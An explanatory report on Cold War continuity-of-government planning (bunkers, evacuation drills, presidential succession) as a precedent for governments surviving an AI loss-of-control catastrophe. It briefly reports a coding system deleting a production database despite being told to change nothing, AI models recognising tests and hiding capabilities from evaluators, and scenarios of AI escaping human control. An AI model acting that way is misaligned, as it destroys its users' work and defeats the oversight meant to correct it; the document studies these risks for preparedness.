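# Cold War Continuity-of-Government Planning as a Precedent for Surviving AI Catastrophe

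## What continuity of government is, and why it is compared with AI catastrophe

Continuity of government is the set of arrangements that keep a lawful national leadership able to make decisions and have them obeyed after a catastrophe. Most are fairly mundane, such as rules for who replaces a dead minister, a second building with working telephones, and copies of important records kept outside the capital. They became a permanent part of government during the Cold War, when the nuclear powers and many of their neighbours dug bunkers and wrote emergency plans in case an enemy destroyed the capital. The best-known American examples are the headquarters built inside mountains at Mount Weather in Virginia and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. Many governments still keep such plans for earthquakes and epidemics as well as war.

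The comparison with artificial intelligence is recent. It starts from a similar worry about who could still act, and with what means, if AI systems escaped human control or brought down the networks a country runs on. Gruetzemacher (2026) draws the parallel in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to such events. He argues that continuity planners faced "the same structural challenge" of preparing under political constraints for civilisation-scale disruption, and he takes their record as a reason to doubt that governments would prepare well for an AI emergency.

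How far the parallel goes depends on which part of continuity planning one has in mind, and on what kind of AI breakdown.

### The vocabulary

New Zealand is a simple example of continuity of government, because its planners worry mainly about a large earthquake in Wellington. Even if the earthquake killed senior officials, someone would still have a lawful claim to be in charge the next morning. If the Governor-General died, the country's most senior judge would automatically take over the office. If ministers died, the surviving ministers could carry on as the government, and other members of parliament could fill the empty posts.

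Continuity of operations sits one level below continuity of government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which oversees this planning in the United States, defines it in its *Continuity of Operations Overview* as "an effort within individual executive departments and agencies" to keep performing their main functions through an emergency. For example, a weather service would maintain continuity of operations if it lost its headquarters in a fire and issued storm warnings from a borrowed hall the same evening, even though the fire had not affected the national leadership. Conversely, a president could be safe in a mountain bunker but have no working department to carry out an order.

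Continuity of operations and continuity of government plans both protect essential functions, the tasks a government has decided it must never stop performing. For the weather service, these would include storm warnings but not school visits. The American federal government has eight essential functions at the national level, and the first is "Enduring Constitutional Government", the survival of the constitutional order. HSToday, a homeland-security news outlet, describes both kinds of continuity planning as programmes to keep these national functions going.

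Planners have two main ways of protecting an office. Relocation moves its leaders or staff to a protected or distant site before or during an attack, as in New Zealand's plan to move Parliament and essential staff to a naval base in Auckland. Devolution leaves the people where they are and hands their duties to others. FEMA's glossary defines it as a transfer of statutory authority and responsibility to other staff at other locations. An example would be a ministry's Auckland branch taking over the national work because its Wellington staff were dead or unreachable. Devolution doesn't require the time and usable road that relocation does, but the people at the other site must have the training and legal powers in advance.

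Most of this planning addresses decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the national leadership. One bomb on a cabinet meeting could be enough. Denmark built two bunker complexes, one in Jutland and one in Zealand, and assigned half the government and half the royal family to each. Cutting ministers off can be as effective as killing them, because ministers in a bunker without working telephone lines can't give the army orders.

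### Why the plans became permanent

For most of its history, the United States had no standing continuity plan. In December 1776, with British forces advancing on Philadelphia, the Continental Congress resolved to meet in Baltimore if it had to leave the city. It left three days later. When the British burned Washington in 1814, Secretary of State James Monroe had a few hours' notice to get the government's records out. His staff saved many of them, but the fire destroyed much of the rest, and the next administration worked in some confusion.

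That was survivable because an army takes time to arrive, so officials can flee and rebuild their offices elsewhere, partly from memory. A nuclear weapon on the capital could kill the president and the likely successors and destroy their offices and files at the same time, leaving nobody to improvise. Any arrangements for governing afterwards therefore had to be in place before an attack.

On 17 April 1952 President Harry Truman signed *Executive Order 10346* (Truman Library), which required every federal department and agency to plan how it would keep performing its "essential functions", both in Washington and elsewhere, in a civil-defence emergency. Each had to consult the Federal Civil Defense Administration, which Truman had created within his Executive Office sixteen months earlier through *Executive Order 10186* (Truman, 1950). The National Security Resources Board could set common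 standards. The President approved whatever concerned functions in Washington, and department heads approved the rest.

Truman also required separate plans for lending federal staff, materials and facilities to the civil-defence effort. He ruled that the two sets of plans could not use the same resources, so an agency could not promise the same clerks and trucks both to the public and to its own survival. The rule addressed a conflict that recurs whenever a government has to choose between protecting itself and helping everybody else.

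Truman's order dealt with what is now called continuity of operations. It contained no instructions about presidential succession, Congress or the courts, so an agency could have complied fully and still not have known whose orders to follow.

### Three grades of AI breakdown

"AI catastrophe" covers events with very little in common, and a plan that suits one may be useless in another. This report therefore divides them into three grades.

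The mildest kind of AI catastrophe is AI-enabled disruption of networks and infrastructure. Someone uses an AI system to attack a power grid or a payment network, or a faulty AI system causes one to fail, and essential services stop. The harm may be very large, but people can still switch the AI system off and repair the damage.

The next scenario is a loss of control that people can reverse, but only with great disruption. AI systems are running outside anyone's control, and regaining it might mean closing data centres or cutting networks on which much of the economy depends. The most serious scenario is an extinction-level catastrophe, an AI-caused event that kills everyone or leaves too few people for humanity to recover.

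The term "loss of control" needs a stricter definition than it usually gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside the control of any person or institution, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This definition has unusually broad backing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote the report with over 100 contributing experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

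The phrase "extremely costly" clarifies the previous edition's test, which was that there should be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording left unclear whether a case still counted as loss of control if recovery was possible but very expensive. Under the new wording, it does. Some other documents still use the older test, including *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and other definitions are much looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's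 behaviour.

Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, which would mean that loss of control has already happened, but under the stricter definition it was a malfunction, because regaining control was simple. The stricter definition is more useful for continuity planning, because losing a database would not require a government to leave its capital.

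Stix and colleagues use a three-part scale that looks similar but sorts events differently. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their cost. They ranked these 12 by economic damage; four ended in human extinction and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. "Deviation" is harm below the level of a national emergency, which they put at about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. An AI-caused blackout costing tens of billions of dollars would count as Bounded, but in the grades used here it is disruption as long as somebody can still turn the system off. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same cost estimate for both, so their chart cannot show an event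 as both severe and short. This weakness matters here because the case continuity planners had most in mind, a nuclear attack on a capital, was expected to be roughly that kind of event.

One outcome fits none of the three grades well. As Gruetzemacher notes, an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. People might live on indefinitely but no longer make the important decisions. A cabinet might survive too, but it is unclear what it could still decide.

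Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find human extinction plausible, while others reject it because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report advises governments that they may need to prepare substantially and early, even though the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are all uncertain.

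### Five questions for every case

A bunker, a succession law and an emergency switch for a data centre are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

**How much warning was there?** Warning time is the interval between recognising an attack and its arrival, and relocation is worth little without it. FEMA (2020) plans for incidents with and without notice, but the trend is towards assuming no warning. Tidal Basin Group's *Federal Continuity Directive and Continuity of Government*, a consultancy's summary of the American rules of December 2023, describes a shift from relying on timely warning to spreading federal work across places and computer systems in advance. An AI catastrophe may be hard to recognise in time. Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Others could be so gradual, as institutions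 hand over one decision after another, that no single moment would prompt an alarm. AI models also now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators may miss a dangerous capability until the model is in use.

Countries differ widely on who must survive for government to continue. New Zealand's Parliament can sit with a speaker, a minister and a clerk. Sweden can replace its parliament in wartime with a delegation of the Speaker and 50 members. A large group is slow to move and expensive to shelter, but one explosion can kill everyone in a small group. In an AI emergency without mass death, the leaders may all be unharmed, and the people the country cannot do without may be the engineers who know how to isolate a data centre or restart a power grid.

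Survivors need the authority to give orders, and other people need to know that they have it. When an air crash near Smolensk in 2010 killed many of Poland's highest civil and military officials, their deputies took over automatically. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian Prime Minister Scott Morrison secretly acquired several extra ministries, in two cases explaining that the minister might fall ill. An inquiry later found this unnecessary because he could have obtained the powers within minutes. Some governments use predelegation, which grants authority in advance for use if nobody can reach the leaders. This allows officials to act when the capital is silent, but creates the risk that somebody uses the authority by mistake. For AI, much depends on who may order a private data centre or a power network to shut down, how quickly, and on what evidence.

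Cold War planners put a great deal of effort into how orders would travel. Even neutral Ireland's bunker at Athlone had a hotline to the British government in Whitehall. Planners expected the enemy to cut the lines. In an AI emergency, the government might also have to cut them itself. Containing an uncontrolled AI system means denying it the computers, networks or power it needs, and officials would probably be using some of the same networks to coordinate the response.

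A cabinet may survive intact and find the country without electricity, food deliveries or clean water. The government might cause much of this damage itself while regaining control, since Gruetzemacher warns that the most drastic shutdowns could disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people. After an extinction-level catastrophe, there would be no public to serve, and the question would be whether enough people were alive anywhere to start again.

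## Mount Weather, Raven Rock and the evacuation drills of the 1950s

During the 1950s, the US government's main plan for surviving a nuclear attack on Washington was to leave before the bombs arrived. It prepared emergency headquarters in the countryside around the capital, and between 1954 and 1961 it rehearsed moving there in drills called Operation Alert. The plan relied on the many hours that bombers needed to cross from the Soviet Union. By 1960, planners knew it would work much less well against missiles.

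### Who would go where

The military's site was Raven Rock, in southern Pennsylvania. Work began in 1951, and by 1953 builders had finished three buildings inside the mountain. Raven Rock was a reserve Pentagon, from which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, could keep commanding the armed forces if they lost the Pentagon itself. In August 1955 the Defense Department approved a rule that Raven Rock would open automatically on an air-defence warning or news of a surprise attack. From October 1961, five staffs based in Washington took turns on duty inside. This arrangement was closer to devolution than to relocation, because some of the people who would take over were already there.

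Mount Weather, in Virginia, was for the civilian government. Officials at the time usually called it High Point. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, then responsible for civil defence, ran it.

Individual agencies had also set up 58 emergency headquarters of their own in an arc reaching 300 miles from Washington, according to the National Security Council's 1959 *Briefing Note for the December 16 NSC Meeting*. In June 1959 the Cabinet approved an interim plan to use 17 of these during the first 30 days after an attack. Only three, Raven Rock, High Point and an Atomic Energy Commission site, already had adequate protection. The other 14 needed about $12 million of building work to protect them against radioactive fallout. Until that was finished, the civilian agencies would all send their emergency staffs to High Point.

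Concentrating the agencies in one place undid much of the benefit of having 58 sites. The National Security Council discussion paper *U. S. Policy on Continental Defense* (July 1960) complained that it had created "a lucrative target near Washington".

Scattering officials over several states made them harder to kill but also harder to assemble for a decision, and the council's advisers disagreed about how much dispersal they wanted. The council's staff and its Planning Board, whose members came from different departments, had 22 places at Raven Rock. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted those places back. The Joint Chiefs argued that board members would be of little use away from their departments and should go to their departments' sites instead. The National Security Council note records the reply that the board needed to work together in one place and could keep in touch with the departments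 by telephone or radio. The planners did, however, expect the Vice President to go to a different site from the President.

Officials had to be able to start work on arrival, wherever they went. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960), a December draft that followed the July paper, called for adequate communications, equipment ready for immediate use, and a permanent staff wherever the President wanted one. The 1955 drill showed that the President would also need certain documents drawn up beforehand. The White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956), a Cabinet paper, required each agency to decide which of its actions were of "supreme national importance", then prepare, copy and distribute the paperwork for them.

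### Operation Alert

The drills tested both the public, who had to take cover when the sirens sounded, and the government. In June 1954, New Yorkers cleared the streets less than two minutes after the signal, CBS News reports. *Civil Defense, 1955*, a U.S. Department of Transportation history that draws heavily on the *New York Times* of the day, describes the 1955 drill as the first civil-defence test in which the government actually left Washington.

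The imaginary attack on 15 June 1955 hit 61 cities, 13 of which had not been told in advance that they would be targets. It began at 1:22 p.m. with New Bedford, Massachusetts. A five-megaton hydrogen bomb then destroyed New York. That evening the Federal Civil Defense Administration estimated 5 million dead, almost as many injured and 10 million homeless. *Soldiers on the Home Front* (Banks, 2017), a paper on the army's role in domestic emergencies, gives 8 million dead.

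About 15,000 government workers left the capital. According to *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), a press report from a few days earlier, they would go to hideaways 30 to 300 miles away. The CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955), which contains the intelligence agencies' instructions, lists the official aims, which were to find out how good the relocation plans were, whether the government could perform its essential wartime functions from the new sites during a long alert, and how it would handle the problems of an attack.

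The same instructions greatly simplified the exercise by telling officials to assume, for their day-to-day wartime work, that no attack had taken place, that Washington was intact and that the government had ordered only a partial relocation. The exercise was therefore a reasonable test of whether an office could function in borrowed premises, but it showed little about how that office would cope with its headquarters gone and half its staff dead.

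President Eisenhower left the White House by car just after noon, more than three hours before the imaginary bomb fell on Washington. His destination was secret. Children along the road recognised him and shouted "Hey, Ike". On the way he signed a proclamation of a civil-defence emergency, and someone in the car radioed the news to the civil-defence administrator. At the relocation site, which PBS describes as a tent city, he met his top officials for 90 minutes and broadcast to the country. The networks had only an hour's notice of the speech, so just two television networks carried it live.

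Several parts of the government did not participate. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles stayed in his office throughout the simulated attack. Congress, which had no secret site to go to, carried on with its business in the Capitol. A deputy director of civil defence for Washington refused to leave, called the exercise "a show", and lost his job.

Communication with the public went badly. More than 100 reporters at an emergency press centre could read about the attacks on a board of news-agency reports hours before any official announcement. In New York the all-clear sounded four minutes early. Many people in Philadelphia, which had no warning that it would be a target, kept walking or driving. Civil-defence officials in Peoria, Illinois, declined to take part because the director thought his volunteers had better things to do than "run around with arm bands on".

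The most revealing failure concerned authority. Banks writes that Eisenhower's first act was to proclaim martial law throughout the United States, which astonished everybody involved, and that the government then ignored the response plans its agencies had carefully rehearsed. The newspaper account quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation mentions only the civil-defence proclamation, which rested on a law Congress passed in 1950. Eisenhower may well have issued both, but they were very different measures. A civil-defence emergency activated powers that Congress had already defined, whereas martial law, which Banks points out the Constitution does not mention, would have put soldiers in charge.

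Banks regards martial law as a result of failed planning. The 1955 case fits this description oddly, because plans existed but the President didn't use them. Faced with millions of simulated deaths, he turned to the one organisation he expected to keep order. An agency can rehearse its own part thoroughly and still depend on a leader who has never thought through his. The Cabinet paper on prepared documents followed nine months later. Banks also reports a rumour that Cold War presidents carried a secret plan containing a draft order for martial law, ready to sign.

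The intelligence agencies used Operation Alert 1956 to test tentative solutions to problems they expected in wartime, according to a CIA planning document. On 5 May 1960 the National Security Council held an unannounced evacuation drill for its own members, which is the best evidence of how a hurried departure might have gone. From 7:20 in the morning, staff telephoned the members to say that the day's meeting would be outside Washington and that helicopters were waiting.

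The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) contains the participants' own accounts of the evacuation. The Secretary of Defense and the acting Secretary of State could not get official cars to the take-off point. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, got one, but it broke down within a hundred yards. The Secretary of Defense had no identification with him, so the marines on the gate at first would not let him through to the helicopter. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs remained in Washington, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had another engagement and the Treasury Secretary was ill. The President's national security adviser, Gordon Gray, nevertheless concluded that the council could assemble "on rather short notice", though it had taken a morning to do so.

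In the drills, officials practiced travel and communications more than making decisions. A proposal attached to the December 1959 briefing note recommended a war game in which teams from each agency would work through a simulated crisis, partly to show the next administration the kinds of decisions it might face. The game would take place under cover of a future Operation Alert so that the public would not notice. In July 1960 the council's planners still noted "no clear agreement" about which decisions senior officials would have to make during an attack and the period of survival after it.

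Public opposition also grew. In 1955 New York State made it an offence not to take cover during a drill, with a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail. When the sirens sounded that June, a group of pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, sat down in City Hall Park in protest. PBS counts 27 protesters, while the highway history reports 28 arrests. Police also arrested a pedestrian in Harlem who refused to enter a shelter and a truck driver who wouldn't leave his truck. The last drill took place in 1961. Fratus, a history writer for the outlet *Coffee or Die*, attributes the end of the drills to falling public support and anti-war protests.

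### Warning time against travel time

The July 1960 discussion paper contains most of the numbers needed to check whether officials could leave Washington before the weapons arrived. Under the Joint Emergency Evacuation Plan, aircraft could take about 50 of the top civilian officials to emergency sites within 40 minutes of an alert. Moving the thousands of more junior officials with emergency jobs required several hours of effective warning.

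Evacuation was workable against bombers because the planners expected several hours' warning of a mass raid, enough to alert the armed forces, consult the President and move the government. Eisenhower's unhurried departure in 1955 followed this kind of timetable.

An intercontinental missile took at most about 30 minutes from launch to impact. The United States was building three large radar stations, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, to detect missiles in flight. The first station opened in September 1960, and once the system was complete in 1963, it would give about 15 minutes' warning of a large attack from Soviet territory. Before the first station opened, the first sign of a missile attack might have been the explosions, reported by an automatic bomb alarm that engineers were still installing. The planners hoped that satellites able to detect a launch would eventually extend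 the warning to about 25 minutes.

Submarines could fire from much closer, so their missiles would arrive far sooner than the 30 minutes estimated for land-based missiles travelling 5,500 nautical miles. At the May 1960 meeting at High Point, a CIA official told the council that observers had seen Soviet submarines apparently equipped for missiles with a range of 350 nautical miles, although nobody had positively identified a test. The December 1960 draft policy offered no active defence against submarine-launched ballistic missiles in flight, and the main protection was to attack the submarine before it fired.

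The table compares these warning times with the two evacuation times.

| Attack | Expected warning | About 50 top officials (40 minutes) | Thousands of other staff (several hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Several hours | Enough time | Enough time if the warning came early |
| Land-based missiles, before the radars | None before the first explosions | Not enough | Not enough |
| Land-based missiles, with all three radars | About 15 minutes | 25 minutes short | Not enough |
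| Land-based missiles, with the proposed satellites | About 25 minutes | 15 minutes short | Not enough |
| Submarine missiles | Less than for land-based missiles | Not enough | Not enough |

This is slightly unfair to the planners, because an official could survive the first explosion by getting far enough from Washington, even if he had not reached the mountain. A plan by the Executive Office of the President for moving the Supreme Court puts the helicopter flight to Mount Weather at about 30 minutes. If the same flight time applied to the 50 officials, they had roughly 10 minutes to hear the alarm, reach the helicopters and take off. With 15 minutes' warning from the radars, that would leave about five minutes of flying before the missiles landed.

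Even this assumes that everybody was close to a landing pad and that nobody spent any time checking whether the warning was real. The experience of May 1960 makes the first assumption hard to believe. The second was impossible because the air-defence commander had to evaluate the radar data before he alerted Washington. Hurrying to a helicopter would also take up time the President needed to order retaliation. The planners doubted that even 25 minutes would be enough to inform the right officials, establish that an attack had really occurred and send out the order.

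Relocating after an attack warning stopped being dependable around 1960. Planners expected Soviet missiles to gravely threaten the main American cities by the end of that year, only eighteen months after the Cabinet had approved the plan to gather the civilian agencies at High Point. They admitted in July that relocation planning still assumed "a degree of warning time more appropriate to the manned-bomber era".

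Leaders could still leave earlier, during a crisis, if intelligence suggested that an attack was coming. Planners called such intelligence strategic warning, but they could not rely on it. According to the December 1960 draft, officials should not assume either that they would have it or that they would lack it, and intelligence would at best show a period of sharply higher risk. A President would then have to decide whether to disrupt the government on evidence that might be wrong.

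Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed an alternative under Washington itself, a very deep command centre for 50 people at a cost of $110 million, but the government never built it. Keeny, in *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 15*, advised the White House that it would significantly improve the chance of the President or his successor surviving. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) accepted that the President could probably reach such a shelter within the time a missile warning allowed, but they opposed it as a military headquarters because they thought 50 people were far too few to run a nuclear war. They considered even a version for 300 too small, and it would cost $310 million, over a third of the proposed five-year budget for the whole national command system. They also doubted that anyone inside could communicate or get out after a direct attack on the city.

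The episode shows that any shelter close enough to reach in 15 minutes was in the middle of the target. Raven Rock was outside the target but too far away to reach in time, so the military arranged for people to live there. By 1962, military command plans also included ships and aircraft on constant ground alert.

### Families, secrecy and stand-ins

Even with plenty of warning, the plan depended on civil servants leaving their families behind. The planners listed this as an assumption in 1960, but the drills could hardly test it because no one's family was in danger during an exercise. The highway history reports similar doubts about members of Congress, who later got their own bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia.

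Secrecy was also weaker than the planners wanted. In 1955, one journalist missed the briefing on confidentiality and published the location of the press centre before the drill began. The *New York Times* doubted that this mattered much, because reporters could hear bellboys at the local hotel discussing what was about to happen. Large building projects are also hard to hide from neighbours, because they need land, workers and roads. At Raven Rock, the government had to go to the county courthouse to take the land from its owners, and local people named the unfinished tunnel "Harry's Hole" after President Truman.

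If the senior officials died, the war and the recovery would be run by the small group of employees already at the emergency sites, which the planners called a cadre. The July 1960 paper describes them as people with limited high-level experience who had not been elected or appointed to lead and were unknown to the public. The planners thought responsibility for decisions might remain in doubt "for an indefinite time". Their suggested remedies included putting more senior people in the cadre, enlarging the list of presidential successors and delegating more authority beforehand. These measures were cheaper than digging shelters and did not depend on officials evacuating before a missile arrived.

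The public had much less protection than the officials who would shelter at Mount Weather. The July paper cites a Defense Department study of a 2,000-megaton attack spread according to population. The study estimated that the attack would kill 130 million of the country's roughly 180 million people without fallout shelters and 49 million with them, not counting later deaths from hunger and disease. Yet a congressional survey found only 1,565 shelters built in two years, although the count was probably incomplete. The administration had expected to spend around $100 million on its shelter policy over three years, but Congress provided about $12 million.

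### The case for saving part of the government

Despite all this, the planners still saw value in the sites. They argued in July 1960 that a breakdown of authority was possible but "by no means" certain. Strategic warning might come, and even without it, they thought, much of the civilian and military leadership could react sensibly within its own field by following succession plans agreed beforehand. Saving a third of a department is much better than losing all of it, and an enemy's missiles might miss, fail or arrive at different times.

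They also valued partial survival as a deterrent. American forces could retaliate only if somebody with authority was alive to give the order and could reach the crews. An enemy confident of killing everyone with that authority might be tempted to strike first. If a few leaders were likely to survive, the enemy would have to expect retaliation. The December draft calls effective continental defence "one of the key deterrents" to an attack on North America. In *Memorandum to Federal Agencies Directing Participation in a National Civil Defense Exercise*, Eisenhower similarly said that public preparedness could "powerfully deter aggression itself". These are statements of belief by people defending their own programmes, and none of the documents offers evidence that the relocation sites changed a Soviet decision.

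The July paper discusses a cheaper way to get the same deterrent effect, by letting subordinate commanders launch the surviving missiles once a certain number of American bases had been hit. This would work even if nobody in Washington was left, so on this view the bunkers were unnecessary. The planners replied that nobody could foresee every way a nuclear war might begin, and that a rule written in advance would allow only the responses its writers had thought of. A living leader could hold weapons back, threaten to use them, or negotiate an end to the war.

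This last argument is more relevant to an AI emergency than the one about deterrence. Fear of retaliation does not prevent accidents, and there is little reason to expect it to restrain an AI system that has escaped control. But officials who had prepared an automatic shutdown would still need someone with the authority to handle problems they had not anticipated, including a shutdown that did more harm than the fault that triggered it.

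## Succession law, the Greenbrier and the National Program Office

The planners of 1960 suggested, among other remedies, a longer list of presidential successors. The existing list, set by a 1947 law, could fail in several ways. Officials tried to make up for this by keeping one Cabinet member away from large gatherings and by building a bunker for Congress. In 1982 President Reagan went further and set up a secret office to hide several possible presidents at once and provide them with staff.

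### The 1947 order and its disputes

The Constitution makes the vice president the successor when a president dies or cannot serve, and leaves Congress to name the officials who come after. The first succession law, in 1792, put the president pro tempore of the Senate next in line, followed by the Speaker of the House. (President pro tempore is a largely ceremonial post, usually held by the longest-serving senator of the majority party.) In 1886 Congress replaced both legislators with the Cabinet. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 put them back, so the Speaker now follows the vice president, then the president pro tempore, then the Cabinet secretaries in the order in which Congress created their posts. Counting the vice president, the line has 18 places.

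President Truman asked for the 1947 change. Two years earlier, when he had no vice president, he had travelled to the Potsdam conference with the Secretary of State, who was next in line. Truman thought an elected politician had a better claim to the presidency than someone the president had appointed. According to Norman Ornstein and Thurgood Marshall Jr. in *Our Perilous Succession Process*, he also thought much more highly of the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, than of the Senate's president pro tempore. Marshall dealt with continuity planning as secretary to President Clinton's Cabinet, and Ornstein helped to create a Continuity of Government Commission after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

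The two legislators' place on the list is doubtful. The Constitution lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President", and elsewhere uses similar words for people outside Congress. A pseudonymous essayist, lockestep1776, argues in *The Wrong Officers in the Line of Succession* that a Speaker is therefore ineligible. Under the Act, the Speaker must resign from Congress before acting as president, which the essayist takes as an admission that the two roles are incompatible. The law of 1792 is evidence against this view, since a Congress that included several framers of the Constitution put legislators first. The essayist replies that the 1792 law was a compromise.

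This question is academic in ordinary times. But after an attack that killed the president and vice president, the Secretary of State could have grounds to claim the presidency over the Speaker, and the armed forces would have to choose between them long before a court could rule.

Including legislators in the line of succession also gives Congress an interest in removing a president. When the House impeached Andrew Johnson in 1868, there was no vice president, so the Senate's president pro tempore stood to replace him. The Senate fell one vote short of convicting Johnson. If the Speaker belongs to the opposing party, an assassination could also give the presidency to the party that lost the election.

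The list has fewer eligible successors than offices. A successor must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, who has lived in the country for 14 years. In April 2026 the post of Secretary of Labor was vacant. Reuters' *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?* (2026) also found it unclear whether Todd Blanche, who was running the Justice Department, would qualify, because the Senate had confirmed him only as its second-in-command. More seriously, as Ornstein and Marshall point out, everyone on the list is based in Washington. Congress had little reason to worry in 1947 about losing them all at once, because no other country had a nuclear weapon.

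### The designated survivor

The usual precaution is a designated survivor, a Cabinet member who stays at a secret location while the others gather for an inauguration or the president's annual speech to Congress. The practice probably dates from the 1950s, but the public list of names begins in January 1984 with Samuel Pierce, the housing secretary. No law requires it. The designated survivor would not necessarily become president, because the office goes to the highest-ranking person left alive in the line of succession. During the 2010 speech, for example, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton was at a conference in London, and she outranked that year's designee.

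On 25 April 2026 a gunman attacked the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in Washington. President Trump, the vice president, the Speaker and much of the Cabinet were there. Nobody died. There was no designated survivor, since presidents don't normally arrange one for a dinner, so the succession depended on the president pro tempore, Chuck Grassley, who had not attended. If the president, vice president and Speaker had died, Grassley, who was 92, could have been acting president until January 2029.

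Even when presidents name a designated survivor, the practice protects only against an attack on one building at a predictable time. The survivor would also take office with most of the president's advisers dead, and might have no experience of defence or foreign policy.

### Replacing Congress, and the Greenbrier

Congress is harder to replace than a president. Most states let the governor appoint a temporary senator, so the Senate could refill fairly quickly. But the Constitution requires an election for every vacant House seat, which takes weeks or months even when the roads and polling stations are intact.

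Mass injury could be worse for Congress than mass death, because voters can fill a dead member's seat but a member in a coma keeps it. The Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be present for it to do business, so enough badly injured members could stop Congress from passing laws for as long as they remained alive and unable to attend.

Ornstein (2026), in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, thinks this nearly happened on 11 September 2001. United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark 45 minutes late, which gave its passengers time to learn about the earlier attacks and realise what the hijackers intended. He thinks the plane would have hit the Capitol at about 9:30 if it had left on time, and killed, injured or trapped hundreds of members. The number is a guess, but fewer casualties would have caused the same legal problem, and he complains that nobody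 has fixed it in the 25 years since.

During the Cold War, the main precaution for Congress was to keep its existing members alive in the bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia. A hotel made good cover because its neighbours expect strangers and deliveries. In *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, Burr (2025) describes how General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, briefed John Kennedy on the government's emergency papers before Kennedy's inauguration. One of them was a document for calling Congress into special session, presumably at the Greenbrier.

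The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for about three decades, until the *Washington Post* exposed it in 1992. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would target every relocation site it knew about, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Even before it was publicized, the Greenbrier bunker, like Raven Rock, was too far from Washington to reach after a missile warning. Members of Congress would have had to leave during a crisis, before any warning came. The bunker also provided no way to elect replacements for members who never arrived.

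### From one shelter to several moving teams

By the late 1970s the executive branch's own arrangements were in poor condition. In April 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, published *Continuity of the Federal Government in a Critical National Emergency: A Neglected Necessity*. The auditors found that the agency coordinating the plans of 30 others lacked the resources for the job and had given them outdated planning assumptions. The groups meant to coordinate the work seldom met.

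The bunkers were also vulnerable. In 1980 the National Security Council's staff noted in *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council* (Office of the Historian) that the locations of the main relocation sites were public knowledge, and concluded that the Soviet Union would use "as many weapons as necessary" to destroy them. The president's flying command post, a converted airliner, could operate for only about 72 hours. The staff wanted an arrangement that could last 30 days without outside supplies.

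They rated the alternatives on four measures. In the table below, a "prepared" site has fallout protection, telephone lines and supplies. An "unprepared" site is an ordinary building, such as a motel, school or armoury, that planners had only chosen in advance.

| Where a successor would go | Survival | Endurance | Ability to do the job | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
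| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
| Prepared site, staying put | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
| Prepared sites, moving between them | Moderate to high | Good | Moderate to good | Low to high |
| Unprepared site, staying put | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
| Unprepared sites, moving between them | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
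| Road convoy, always moving | High | Poor | Poor | High |

The ratings show a conflict between hiding and governing. A submarine is very hard to find, but the Navy doubted that one could handle a president's volume of messages. Connecting it to the networks that report an attack would also give away its position. A president could govern well from a fixed building with good telephone lines, but a missile could destroy it. The staff's preferred compromise was for successors to move at random between ordinary buildings, such as motels, with two to four sets of communications equipment and support staff for each successor. An enemy would have to find the right building and hit it before the occupants moved on. The staff called the comparison a "logical starting point" and admitted that it did not rest on definitive analysis.

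On 30 June 1980, President Carter approved a new system to support possible presidential successors. *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (Office of the Historian, 1980) required it to support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. A successor would need to command the armed forces, negotiate with enemies and allies, and run domestic affairs, all during repeated nuclear attacks. Six weeks later, the Secretary of Defense's memorandum *Continuity of Government/C3I* (Department of Defense, 1980) created a Joint Program Office to develop the system. The office's staff came from the Defense and State Departments, FEMA and the office of the Director of Central Intelligence.

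Reagan enlarged the project. On 14 September 1982 he signed National Security Decision Directive 55, "Enduring National Leadership", which created the National Program Office. Vice President George H. W. Bush supervised it, and Oliver North, a Marine officer later at the centre of the Iran-Contra scandal, managed it at the National Security Council. The journalist James Mann, who revealed much of how the programme worked, says in *The Armageddon Plan* (2004) that the inspiration came from within the Reagan administration, but Carter's directive shows that the main idea was at least two years older.

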